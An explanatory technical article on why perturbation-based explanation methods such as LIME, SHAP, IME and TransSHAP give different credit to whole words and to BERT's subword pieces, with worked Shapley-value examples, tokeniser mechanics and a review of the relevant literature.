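# Why perturbation-based explanations struggle with subword tokens in transformer models

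## How do perturbation-based explanations work, and what does BERT read?

Perturbation-based methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. They change part of the input, run the model again, and convert the change in output into a number for that part. The number is called an *attribution*, and the part of the input that receives it, whatever its size, is called a *feature*. These methods treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so the same code can explain a decision tree, a random forest or a neural network. Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021) describe IME, LIME and SHAP as the most widely used methods. *BERT meets Shapley*, their paper, adapts SHAP to BERT under the name TransSHAP.

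BERT is a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. It is built on the transformer, a neural network in which the representation of each position in a text can draw on all the others. Developers usually fine-tune BERT by continuing its training on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. BERT reads text as *subword tokens*, or pieces, from a fixed vocabulary, and a word that isn't in the vocabulary is split into several pieces. A perturbation-based explanation method needs a list of features to hide, and the candidates for BERT include the words on the page and the pieces that enter the network.

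Suppose a BERT classifier gives the sentence "The film was unwatchable and dull" a 0.96 probability of being a negative review. (This and all later probabilities for the sentence are invented to keep the arithmetic short.) An explanation should show how much of that prediction is due to "unwatchable", how much to "dull", and so on.

### Hiding part of a sentence

A common notation for these methods comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). A vector $z'$ of $M$ zeros and ones records which of an input's $M$ features are visible (1) and which are hidden (0). A function $h_x$ maps the vector back to an input that the model $f$ then scores. If the features of the example are its six words, the vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) hides the fourth. The classifier receives "The film was and dull" if $h_x$ deletes hidden words, or the same words with a placeholder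 in the gap if $h_x$ inserts one. A vector of six ones always gives back the original sentence, because $h_x$ is specific to that sentence.

The visible features form a *coalition* $S$, and the model's output on the perturbed text is the *value function*:

$$v(S) = f(h_x(z')), \quad \text{where } z'_i = 1 \text{ exactly when } i \in S$$

An attribution method gets information about the model only through $v$. Methods differ in which coalitions they evaluate and in how they compute attributions from the resulting values.

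The designer has to choose how $h_x$ fills the gap, which is called the *removal method*. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, whose features are the presence or absence of words in a text or, in photographs, of patches of similar pixels that turn grey when hidden. The paper also argues that features need not be the model's own inputs. A text classifier may compute with embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words), but an explanation for people should use something they understand, such as words. The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. For instance, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why.

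### One feature at a time

The simplest attribution hides one feature, leaves the rest in place, and takes the difference. With $N$ for the set of all features, the *leave-one-out* score of feature $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Suppose hiding "unwatchable" lowers the classifier's probability for "negative" from 0.96 to 0.81. The word's leave-one-out score is then 0.96 − 0.81 = 0.15. A positive score means that the word raised the probability of the predicted class, and a negative score means that it lowered it. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes a method of this type called EXPLAIN, which replaces the hidden value with each value the feature can take and averages the predictions, giving common values more weight.

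Leave-one-out needs only one extra run of the model per feature, but it gives misleading scores when features overlap. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of a model that computes "A or B". When both inputs are 1, hiding either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough. Both inputs therefore score zero, even though together they are the entire reason for the output.

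The scores can also come out too large. In Robnik-Šikonja's example, a perfect model predicts whether the sum of three binary attributes is odd or even and ignores a fourth attribute. Hiding any one of the three drops the model's confidence from 1 to 0.5, so each scores 0.5, and the fourth correctly scores 0. But the three scores add up to 1.5, even though the model's confidence is only 0.5 higher than it would be with no information.

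### LIME: a straight line through random perturbations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many features at once, at random, and fits a simple model to the outcomes. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw how many features to keep, then which ones. From the running example this might produce "film unwatchable and", then "The was dull", and so on for some thousands of samples. The classifier scores each one. LIME then looks for the linear function $g$ of the zeros and ones that best reproduces those scores, minimising

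$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the perturbed text and $z'$ is its vector of zeros and ones. $D$ is a distance between the perturbed text and the original (cosine distance for text), and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $\pi_x$ falls off with distance. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. To keep the explanation short, LIME gives at most $K$ words a non-zero coefficient. It picks them with the Lasso, a regression technique that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refits by least squares.

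The weighting makes the explanation local. For a sentence of six different words, a sample that keeps $k$ of them lies at cosine distance $1 - \sqrt{k/6}$ from the original, which is about 0.09 for five words kept and 0.59 for one. With an arbitrary width of $\sigma = 0.25$, the five-word sample gets a weight of about 0.89 and the one-word sample about 0.004, so the fit depends almost entirely on texts that are nearly intact. A different $\sigma$ would give different weights and, in general, different attributions, and the method provides no principled way to choose one.

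### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the *Shapley value* in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to split the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. He derived it from a list of requirements that a fair division should meet. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output when all the features are hidden.

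The running example shows the calculation if the four plainer words stay visible throughout and only "unwatchable" and "dull" come and go:

| Visible, besides "The film was … and" | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| neither word | 0.50 |
| "dull" only | 0.81 |
| "unwatchable" only | 0.90 |
| both words | 0.96 |

Two words can be added in two orders. If "unwatchable" is added first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.40. If it is added second, it contributes 0.15, the same as its leave-one-out score. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.275. For "dull", the contributions are 0.31 and 0.06, which average to 0.185. The two Shapley values sum to 0.46, the full increase from 0.50 to 0.96. The leave-one-out scores, 0.15 and 0.06, sum to 0.21, less than half of that increase.

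For $n$ features the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ when it joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore averages over orders, as in the two-word case, but groups orders with the same coalition before $i$ into one term.

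Štrumbelj and Kononenko set out the four axioms that single this formula out:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the whole difference in output, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same attribution.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never makes a difference receives zero.
- **Additivity:** if a game is the sum of two games, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

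No other rule satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list. The main addition is consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko also explain the formula by breaking each $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ into separate effects, one for every subset of features, which will matter later for words split into pieces. In the table, "unwatchable" alone is worth 0.40 and "dull" alone 0.31, but together they are worth 0.46 rather than 0.71. The missing 0.25 is a negative *interaction* between the two words, presumably because either one is nearly enough to signal a negative review. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features involved, so each word's value falls by 0.125, leaving 0.275 and 0.185 as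 before. For "A or B", where the model's output would average 3/4 with both inputs unknown, the rule gives each input 1/8. In the parity example, all of the 0.5 is one three-way interaction, so each of the three relevant attributes gets 1/6.

The uniqueness result holds for a given $v$ but doesn't specify how to construct $v$. This is Sundararajan and Najmi's main criticism of the literature in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020). One option is to replace hidden features with the values of a fixed *baseline* input. Another is to draw replacements at random and average the model's outputs. A third, which Lundberg and Lee use to define SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), is to take the model's expected output given the visible features. All three yield Shapley values, but those values can differ greatly. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a case in which the third option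 credits a feature that the model never uses.

### IME and Kernel SHAP: estimating the average

Although a program could test all 64 coalitions of six words, thirty words have more than a billion, so practical methods estimate the Shapley value from a sample of them.

IME (Interactions-based Method for Explanation), the method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, samples orders. To estimate the contribution of feature $i$ it repeats four steps:

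1. Draw a random order of the features, and a random other input $y$.
2. Build one input in which feature $i$ and everything before it in the order keep their original values, while the rest take their values from $y$.
3. Build a second input that is identical except that feature $i$ also takes its value from $y$.
4. Run the model on both and record the difference.

The estimate is the average of the recorded differences. Štrumbelj and Kononenko designed this method for tables of data, but it can be applied to text by treating word positions as columns. Suppose the order begins "dull", "The", "unwatchable", and the random input is "A warm and funny little gem". To score "unwatchable", IME would compare the model's output on "The warm and unwatchable little dull" with its output on "The warm and funny little dull".

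The error shrinks as the number of samples grows. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that, assuming the worst possible variance, about 65,000 samples per feature keep 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the true value, however many features there are. Real variances are much lower. On their synthetic data sets, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably small error, and more than ten thousand gave estimates very close to exact. But the number of model runs grows with every feature. At a thousand samples per feature and two model runs per sample, six words require 12,000 runs. Explaining one prediction of a boosted classifier with 279 features took more than an hour on their laptop.

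Kernel SHAP gets at the same quantity by regression. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's linear fit would return Shapley values if its weights were right, and they worked out which weights those are. Kernel SHAP chooses $\phi_0, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ to minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - \bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\bigr)\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

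For six features, a coalition of one or five gets a weight of 1/6, a coalition of two or four gets 1/24, and a coalition of three gets 1/36. Unlike LIME's weights, these are symmetric: a text with one word left counts as much as a text with one word missing, and texts with half their words missing count least. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so in practice the fit must match the model exactly at both ends, which enforces the efficiency axiom. Each run of the model helps estimate all the attributions at once, so Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs than IME for similar accuracy.

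*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) formulates this objective for text using the tokens from the model's own tokeniser as features. It "drops" a token by replacing it with the vocabulary's unknown token.

### Why the vocabulary has pieces in it

A neural language model stores a learned vector for every entry in its vocabulary, so the vocabulary must be finite, and keeping it small saves memory and makes the model faster. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) puts the usual limit for translation systems of the time at 30,000 to 50,000 words. Languages exceed such limits because speakers keep coining names, compounds and inflected forms. Keeping words whole is possible but requires a much larger vocabulary. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) describes English versions of BERT that do so with 500,000 to 1.9 million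 entries, compared with about 30,500 in the original. Using single characters would solve the problem with a tiny vocabulary, but the sequences would be very long, and the network would have to carry information over greater distances.

Subword tokens are a compromise that keeps frequent words whole and splits rare words into parts that recur in other words. Sennrich and colleagues had some reason to expect this to work. They examined 100 rare words from German training text and found that 56 were compounds, 21 were names, and most of the 100 looked translatable from their parts.

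BERT uses the WordPiece tokeniser, which Schuster and Nakajima devised for Japanese and Korean (*Between words and characters*, 2021). *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works in BERT. The tokeniser first splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation. Then, within each word, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, removes it, and repeats on what is left. Entries that continue a word carry the prefix "##", so "able" and "##able" are separate entries with separate learned vectors.

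The procedure might split "unwatchable" as follows, though the actual result depends on which strings the vocabulary contains. If "un" is the longest beginning of the word in the vocabulary, the tokeniser takes it first. It then matches "watchable" only against entries marked "##". If the longest match is "##watch", "##able" remains, and the result is un, ##watch, ##able. According to the PaddleNLP documentation, the standard lower-case English BERT splits "puppeteer" into puppet, ##eer. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* gives loss, ##less for "lossless".

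The search is greedy and never reconsiders a match. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of a, abcdx, ##b, ##c, ##cdy and ##dz. The tokeniser splits "abcdz" into a, ##b, ##c and ##dz. For "abcd", it matches a, ##b and ##c, then fails because no entry covers the final "d". It then discards the partial result and replaces the entire word with the unknown token.

*Byte-pair encoding*, which RoBERTa and GPT-2 use, builds words up instead. Sennrich and colleagues adapted it from a data-compression algorithm. Training starts from single characters plus an end-of-word symbol, then repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new symbol. The only setting is the number of merges, which determines the size of the vocabulary. To split a new word, the tokeniser breaks it into characters and applies the learned merges. From the words "low", "lowest",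 "newer" and "wider", for example, the algorithm can learn to join r with the end-of-word symbol, then l with o, then lo with w, then e with the word-final r. It then splits "lower", which was not among the four, into low and a word-final er. This version marks the end of a word, whereas BERT's "##" marks a continuation. According to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, WordPiece marks a whole word as unknown if it contains an unfamiliar character, while byte-pair encoding marks only that character as unknown.

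Neither procedure uses a dictionary of roots and suffixes to split words. Many pieces still coincide with meaningful parts, and Song and colleagues liken subword units to morphemes, the smallest such parts. But Sennrich and colleagues acknowledge that some of their splits are opaque, meaning that the parts can't be translated separately.

### The tokens that are not text

BERT's vocabulary also includes a few reserved tokens that don't stand for any text: CLS, SEP, PAD and MASK. Their names appear in square brackets in the vocabulary file, as does that of the unknown token, UNK.

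CLS, short for classification, opens every input. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses the network's final vector at this position as a summary of the whole sequence, and a sentiment classifier computes its probabilities from that vector. SEP, the separator, closes a sentence or divides two, such as a question and its answer. Software usually processes texts in batches, with every text in a batch the same length, so it adds PAD tokens to the end of shorter ones. A second list of ones and zeros, which McCormick (2019) calls mask IDs and most libraries call the attention mask, marks for the network which positions hold real tokens and which hold padding.

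Despite the similar name, the MASK token is something different and belongs to BERT's pre-training. Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the pieces in each sequence at random and train the network to predict them. Of the selected pieces, 80% become MASK, 10% become a random token, and 10% stay the same. This mixture is meant to reduce the mismatch between pre-training and fine-tuning, where MASK does not occur.

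The running example, lower-cased by the uncased version of BERT, therefore reaches the network as ten tokens: CLS, the, film, was, un, ##watch, ##able, and, dull, SEP. For each token, BERT adds up three vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to (here there is only one). CLS and SEP carry none of the review's text, so an explanation would normally leave them in place. It can then hide either the six words, which gives 64 coalitions, or the eight pieces, which gives 256. The Shapley formula works on either list, and a variant, the Owen value, works on the pieces grouped into their words.

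## What exactly is said to break, and which part has been fixed?

Kokalj and colleagues wrote in 2021 that IME, LIME and SHAP have trouble with text, and with subword input in particular, because credit for an output "cannot be simply assigned to clearly defined units such as words, phrases, or sentences". They gave this claim one sentence and ran no experiment to test it. The rest of their short paper describes a way to run SHAP on BERT and a new chart for displaying the result.

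Their sentence covers several difficulties that need different remedies:

- The software did not fit. SHAP's general-purpose explainer expected a table of numbers, whereas BERT takes a sequence of tokens.
- The unit of credit is unclear. The Shapley formula gives no reason to prefer the word "unwatchable" to its three pieces, or the reverse.
- Hiding a piece damages the text. Without "un", BERT receives the middle and end of a word that has no beginning. This is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike those the model was trained on, so the output may reflect the damage rather than the missing content.

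Better code can completely fix the first of these problems, but even perfect code would not make the unit of credit any clearer. The effect of damaged text depends on the model, so only experiments can show how large it is.

### Kernel SHAP was written for tables

The SHAP library is the Python package that implements Lundberg and Lee's methods. Its Kernel SHAP explainer needs a function that takes a matrix, with one row per sample and one column per feature, and returns the model's outputs. It also needs a background data set with the same columns. According to SHAP's documentation, most models cannot handle missing values, so the explainer replaces a hidden feature with values from the same column of the background data. The library's version of IME uses the same input format.

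This works reasonably well for data such as loan applications with columns for age, income and debt. To hide an applicant's income, the explainer replaces it with other applicants' incomes, and every row it builds still looks like a loan application.

BERT's input resembles such a table because the tokeniser converts each piece to its number in the vocabulary. But the rows can differ in length, so they don't form a matrix. "The film was unwatchable and dull" has eight pieces, while "A warm and funny little gem" has six if the vocabulary contains all its words. Padding the shorter row makes the lengths equal, but a column still doesn't mean the same thing in every row. The fifth column would hold "##watch" for one review and "little" for the other. Kernel SHAP could therefore hide "##watch" by replacing it with "little", and BERT would receive the, film, was, un, little, ##able, and, dull.

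Vocabulary numbers are also labels rather than quantities, so the average of two of them belongs to an unrelated subword, if it belongs to any. This matters because SHAP's documentation suggests shrinking a large background set with k-means, which groups similar rows and represents each group by its average.

None of this follows from the mathematics of the methods. The function $h_x$ can return either a sentence or a row of numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues defined LIME's text features as words, so its text explainer takes a rule for splitting text and a function that scores strings. The published code of TransSHAP uses both to run LIME on a BERT classifier. The software difficulty was therefore a limitation of SHAP's explainers, not of perturbation-based methods in general.

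### How TransSHAP gets around the table

Kokalj and colleagues left Kernel SHAP as it was and wrote a layer that translates between its tables and BERT's text:

1. Split the text into words. For tweets they used a tokeniser made for Twitter, which keeps emojis as units, and removed all punctuation except exclamation and question marks.
2. Give every distinct word a number, so that the text becomes a row of numbers. The code builds its word list from the training tweets and brings all rows to a common length.
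3. Pass the row to Kernel SHAP, which hides words by replacing their numbers with numbers from the background data.
4. Turn each perturbed row back into words, and only then split it into pieces with BERT's tokeniser.
5. Run BERT on the pieces and return the class probabilities to Kernel SHAP, which computes the attributions.

In the running example, the row might be 17, 204, 9, 3310, 4, 871. To hide "unwatchable", Kernel SHAP replaces 3310 with another number, perhaps 52. If 52 stands for "funny", BERT then scores the sentence "The film was funny and dull".

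The method works because Kernel SHAP chooses what to hide before words are split into pieces, so the pieces of a word always appear or disappear together. TransSHAP never has to score a piece or give BERT part of a word. But this only avoids the question of whether words or pieces should receive credit. Kokalj and colleagues chose words and didn't compare the result with scores for pieces.

Their demonstration code also retains some of the awkwardness of the table format. It summarises the training tweets as 50 k-means centres, computed from the word numbers. Neighbouring numbers don't indicate related words, so the words that replace those removed from a tweet are more or less arbitrary. The code displays scores only for the positions the tweet occupies. If Kernel SHAP assigns any credit to the empty positions at the end of the row, the displayed scores won't add up to the full change in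 output. The code also uses just 64 samples per explanation, compared with a library default of 2,048 plus twice the number of columns.

One of the paper's examples is a tweet complaining about people who "put lol" in a serious conversation. TransSHAP gives "hate" a large score towards negative sentiment and "lol" a small score against it. Scores that look sensible are weak evidence that 64 samples are enough for a 13-word tweet, which has 8,192 coalitions.

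### The tweets and the survey

The demonstration used 87,428 English tweets that human annotators had labelled positive, negative or neutral. Kokalj and colleagues used them to fine-tune CroSloEngual BERT, a model pre-trained on Croatian, Slovene and English. The fine-tuned model reached 66.6% accuracy.

That accuracy is not as poor as it sounds. Robnik-Šikonja, Reba and Mozetič (2020), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Sentiment Classifiers*, report 66% for the same base model on a larger set of 103,034 English tweets, where always guessing the most common label gives 44%. Human annotators also often disagree about these tweets. On F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the positive and negative classes, the model scored 0.67 against the labels and annotators scored 0.67 against each other. An explanation method can be applied to wrong predictions as well as right ones, so the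 classifier's accuracy does not measure the quality of the explanations.

Kokalj and colleagues evaluated TransSHAP with an online survey. The 38 people who completed it were researchers and PhD students from outside the project, and most had some experience with classifiers or explanation methods. Each person saw three charts for the same example, produced by LIME, SHAP and TransSHAP. LIME's chart sorts the words by the size of their scores, whereas TransSHAP's shows them in sentence order.

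| | LIME | TransSHAP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for layout (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.66 | 2.42 |
| Would use the method | 44.7% | 42.1% | 34.2% |
| Share of votes in the overall ranking | 54.3% | 40.0% | 5.7% |

LIME came first overall, although respondents preferred TransSHAP's layout. The differences are small, and so is the sample. Of the 38 respondents, 44.7% is 17 people and 42.1% is 16. The shares in the overall ranking correspond to 19, 14 and 2 votes out of 35, so three respondents probably skipped that question.

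All of this concerns the visualisations. Respondents could not check *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. One way to test it is to remove the highest-scored words and measure how far the predicted probability falls. Kokalj and colleagues didn't run a faithfulness test, so their results give no reason to trust TransSHAP's scores more or less than scores for individual pieces.

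The TransSHAP paper also warns that filling gaps with randomly sampled words, as its method does, "may produce unintelligible and grammatically wrong sentences". Hiding "unwatchable" could give "The film was Tuesday and dull", and it's hard to say what BERT's output for that sentence reveals about "unwatchable". As future work, the paper proposes using language models to pick replacements that suit the part of speech and the context, and predicts that this would make explanations faster and less variable. It also proposes extending the features from single words to groups of words that belong together. Both plans address difficulties that remain after Kernel SHAP runs on BERT without errors.

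### The SHAP library now accepts a tokeniser

Kokalj and colleagues wrote that SHAP had no support for BERT-like models with subword input, but this was out of date by the time they presented the paper on 19 April 2021. SHAP's *Release notes* show that a redesign in August 2020 separated the code that hides features (*maskers*) from the algorithms that compute attributions. A test version of a text explainer followed in November, and support for transformer text models was added on 14 January 2021. Later releases extended that support, and one in March 2024 fixed a fault in hiding text with certain tokenisers.

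With the current SHAP library, a user supplies a tokeniser and a function that takes a list of strings and returns scores. *Using custom functions and tokenizers* demonstrates this on a BERT classifier for six emotions. The tokeniser can be BERT's own, a rule that splits text at spaces and punctuation, or a function the user writes. SHAP's documentation says it must return token IDs, along with either the tokens' positions in the text or a way to turn them back into text. The masker replaces hidden tokens with a placeholder and passes the resulting string to the model. Explaining a text model therefore no longer requires a table or columns of equal length, although Kernel SHAP itself still takes a matrix.

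The tutorial explains the text "i didnt feel humiliated", using a function that splits it into words. The attributions for "sadness", in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability), are −0.197 for "i", −0.092 for "didnt", 1.217 for "feel" and 6.54 for "humiliated". They add up to about 7.47, which is the difference between the model's output for the full text (5.63) and for the fully hidden text (−1.84), as the efficiency axiom requires. With BERT's own tokeniser, the library would give a separate score to each piece of any word that BERT splits. The code would still run, and the scores would still add up to the difference between the two outputs. The library accepts whichever unit the user chooses but doesn't help with the choice.

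### Working software leaves two choices open

Papers that use these tools in 2026 still face both remaining difficulties. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examines models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, including in medical triage. Before applying SHAP or LIME, Delaunay has to decide whether the features are words or subword tokens, and whether to delete a hidden feature or replace it with a placeholder. The choice of unit affects more than rare words, because the tokeniser also splits blood-pressure readings such as "68/40" into several pieces. Delaunay makes words the main unit and uses subword tokens as a check. Delaunay also warns that masking tokens produces inputs unlike the training data, on which a model may behave erratically.

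*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to score whole sentences instead of smaller units. It argues that hiding individual tokens corrupts the syntax and adds noise. It describes standard LIME as working on subword tokens, although Ribeiro and colleagues defined it on words. The objection also applies to hiding whole words. "The film was and dull" contains no broken words but is not an English sentence. Perturbation methods already had this problem with text, and hiding subword tokens adds to it by damaging the words themselves.

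Much the same is true of the unit that receives credit. In *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022) review 41 methods and consider single words too restrictive as features for text, because words interact strongly and their contribution depends on context. They recommend scoring text at several levels, up to entire sentences. On that view, replacing subword pieces with words makes explanations easier to read but doesn't identify the right unit.

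A common compromise is to let SHAP score the pieces of a word and then add up the scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does this for classifiers of biased news, on the grounds that summing preserves the additive property of Shapley values. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses the same procedure to find the words that make a prompt unsafe, and labels a word unsafe if its total exceeds a threshold. Adding preserves the total over the whole text, but it doesn't guarantee that "unwatchable" gets the score it would have received if SHAP had treated it as one feature.

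## Why do the scores of a word's pieces not add up to the score of the word?

The Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the features that produce it. A whole word counts as one feature, but the same word in three pieces counts as three. The word's share of any effect it produces together with other words can therefore depend on how the tokeniser splits it, even if the classifier behaves the same.

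Sampling error and damaged text can add to this mismatch, but it exists without them. To isolate it, assume a perfect removal method, which takes away the information in the hidden pieces and disturbs nothing else. Assume also a very crude classifier, which outputs 1 ("negative") if it receives "dull" or all $k$ pieces of "unwatchable", and 0 otherwise:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ contains "dull" or all } k \text{ pieces of "unwatchable"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

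The other four words of "The film was unwatchable and dull" never make a difference, so they score zero by the dummy axiom and the calculation can ignore them.

### Splitting the word moves credit to "dull"

When the features are whole words, the two words can be added in two orders. In each order, the first word raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word's average score is 1/2.

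Now suppose the tokeniser splits "unwatchable" into two pieces, un and ##watchable. Three features can appear in six orders:

| Order of appearance | Feature that raises the output to 1 |
|---|---|
| un, ##watchable, dull | ##watchable |
| ##watchable, un, dull | un |
| un, dull, ##watchable | dull |
| ##watchable, dull, un | dull |
| dull, un, ##watchable | dull |
| dull, ##watchable, un | dull |

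Each piece gets 1/6 and "dull" gets 4/6. The pieces of "unwatchable" now total 1/3, although the word had 1/2 as a single feature.

More generally, when a word has $k$ pieces, a piece gets credit only if "dull" comes last among the $k+1$ features. That happens in one of every $k+1$ orders, so the word's total is $1/(k+1)$ and "dull" gets $k/(k+1)$. For the three pieces un, ##watch and ##able, the word totals 1/4 (1/12 per piece) and "dull" gets 3/4.

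These are exact Shapley values. IME and Kernel SHAP estimate them, so running either method for longer brings the scores closer to 1/4 and 3/4, not back to 1/2 each.

A less crude classifier shows the same effect. In the earlier table of probabilities, "unwatchable" (0.40 alone) and "dull" (0.31 alone) had an interaction of −0.25, which was split equally between them to give scores of 0.275 and 0.185. If the classifier ignores "unwatchable" unless all three of its pieces are present, the interaction is instead split equally among four features, the three pieces and "dull". The pieces of "unwatchable" then total 0.40 − 3 × 0.0625 = 0.2125, and "dull" scores 0.31 − 0.0625 = 0.2475. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.46, but splitting "unwatchable" into pieces makes "dull" the higher-scoring word.

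### Splitting can also raise a word's total

Suppose instead that any single piece of the word is enough for the classifier. A long drug name, for example, might reveal the topic of a text through any of its fragments, though this is hard to imagine for "unwatchable". Whichever of the $k$ pieces and "dull" comes first then raises the output to 1, so by symmetry each gets $1/(k+1)$. The word's total rises to $k/(k+1)$. With three pieces, that is 3/4, and "dull" drops to 1/4.

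Splitting a word also raises its total if the classifier needs both words. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example that fits this case, a product of three inputs that each equal 1. The Shapley value gives each input 1/3. If a method first divides the credit between the third input and the product of the other two, and then divides the product's share between those two, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the first two inputs are the pieces of one word, the word gets 1/2 as a unit and 2/3 as the sum of its pieces. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example to criticise Deep SHAP, which passes credit backwards through a neural network layer by layer, because its result depends on how the network arranges its multiplications.

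Multiplying the scores of long words by some factor cannot correct for splitting, because the direction of the error depends on how the classifier uses the word and its surroundings, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

### When the two scores agree

The totals agree if the pieces of the word do not interact with the rest of the text. In symbols, let $W$ be the set of pieces of the word, and suppose that the value function is a sum of two parts, one that depends only on the visible pieces of $W$ and one that depends only on everything else:

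$$v(S) = a(S \cap W) + b(S \setminus W)$$

Whatever order the features appear in, the first part starts at $a(\emptyset)$, changes only when a piece of the word appears, and ends at $a(W)$. The contributions of the pieces therefore sum to $a(W) - a(\emptyset)$ in every order, and so do their averages over all orders. If the whole word is one feature, it also contributes $a(W) - a(\emptyset)$ whenever it appears, so its score equals the sum of the pieces' scores. This holds however the pieces interact with each other, so a word that means nothing until it is complete does not by itself make the scores differ.

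In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove a version of this for groups of columns in a table. They also require the groups to be statistically independent, because their value function is the model's expected output given the visible features. With that value function, correlated words would interact even in an additive model. If "unwatchable" and "dull" tend to occur in the same reviews, seeing one raises the expected output partly because the other is likely to be there. A value function that deletes hidden words or replaces them with a fixed placeholder doesn't depend on such correlations, so additivity is the only condition needed.

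The condition is sufficient but not necessary. To see exactly which interactions matter, break $v$ into a separate effect $m(T)$ for every set of features $T$, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko do. Suppose $T$ contains $a$ pieces of the word and $b$ features from outside it, and that the tokeniser leaves all the other words whole. The equal split gives the pieces together a share of $a/(a+b)$, whereas the undivided word would receive $1/(1+b)$. The effect therefore changes the word's total by

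$$m(T)\left(\frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{1}{1+b}\right) = m(T)\,\frac{b\,(a-1)}{(a+b)(1+b)}$$

The gap is zero if $b = 0$ (the effect stays inside the word) or $a = 1$ (only one piece is involved), so it arises only when an effect joins at least two pieces of the word to something outside it. For example, if "dull" and "##watch" interact but "un" and "##able" are not involved, the scores of the pieces still add up to the score of the word.

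The change has the same sign as $m(T)$. In the first example, the only effect that matters is an interaction of −1 between "dull" and all $k$ pieces. For $k = 3$ the formula gives −1 × 2/8 = −1/4, which lowers the word's score from 1/2 to 1/4. Words that duplicate each other's evidence have negative interactions like this one, and film reviews contain many such words. If the classifier ignores incomplete words, explanations of these reviews will tend to understate the importance of words that the tokeniser splits.

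Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, reach a similar result for groups of table columns, using a value function that measures a model's accuracy rather than one output. When they subtract the sum of the features' scores from the group's score, effects inside the group cancel, and so do effects between two features from different groups. The remainder comes from interactions among three or more features that cross group boundaries. They suggest using it to measure how much such interaction a model has learned. For text, the difference between a word's score and the sum of its pieces' scores could serve the same purpose, but calculating it requires the word's score, so the sum would no longer be needed to estimate that score.

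Jullum and colleagues also ran simulations with ten normally distributed features in three or five groups. In a linear model, the gap between grouped and summed scores grew with the correlation between features. Adding products of two features from different groups did not change the gap, as the algebra predicts. But when they used non-linear terms in two features from different groups, they found a large gap even when the features were independent. The gap should be zero in that case, because each term joins only two features. They estimated every expected value from 1,000 random draws, and error in those estimates may partly explain the gap.

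### The same calculation for LIME

LIME does not compute Shapley values, so its scores differ from them. A simplified version of LIME, which is easy to work out by hand, hides each feature independently with probability 1/2 and fits a linear function to the outputs without weighting the samples. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that the coefficients of a linear fit that weights all coalitions equally are *Banzhaf values*. A feature's Banzhaf value is its marginal contribution averaged over all coalitions of the other features, each counted once.

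When the crude classifier is given whole words, "dull" makes a difference only if "unwatchable" is hidden, which happens half the time. Each word therefore scores 1/2, as before. If "unwatchable" is split into $k$ pieces, "dull" makes a difference unless all $k$ are visible, so its score is $1 - 1/2^k$. A piece makes a difference only if "dull" is hidden and the other $k-1$ pieces are visible, which has probability $1/2^k$. The scores of the $k$ pieces therefore add up to $k/2^k$. With three pieces, "unwatchable" totals 3/8 and "dull" scores 7/8.

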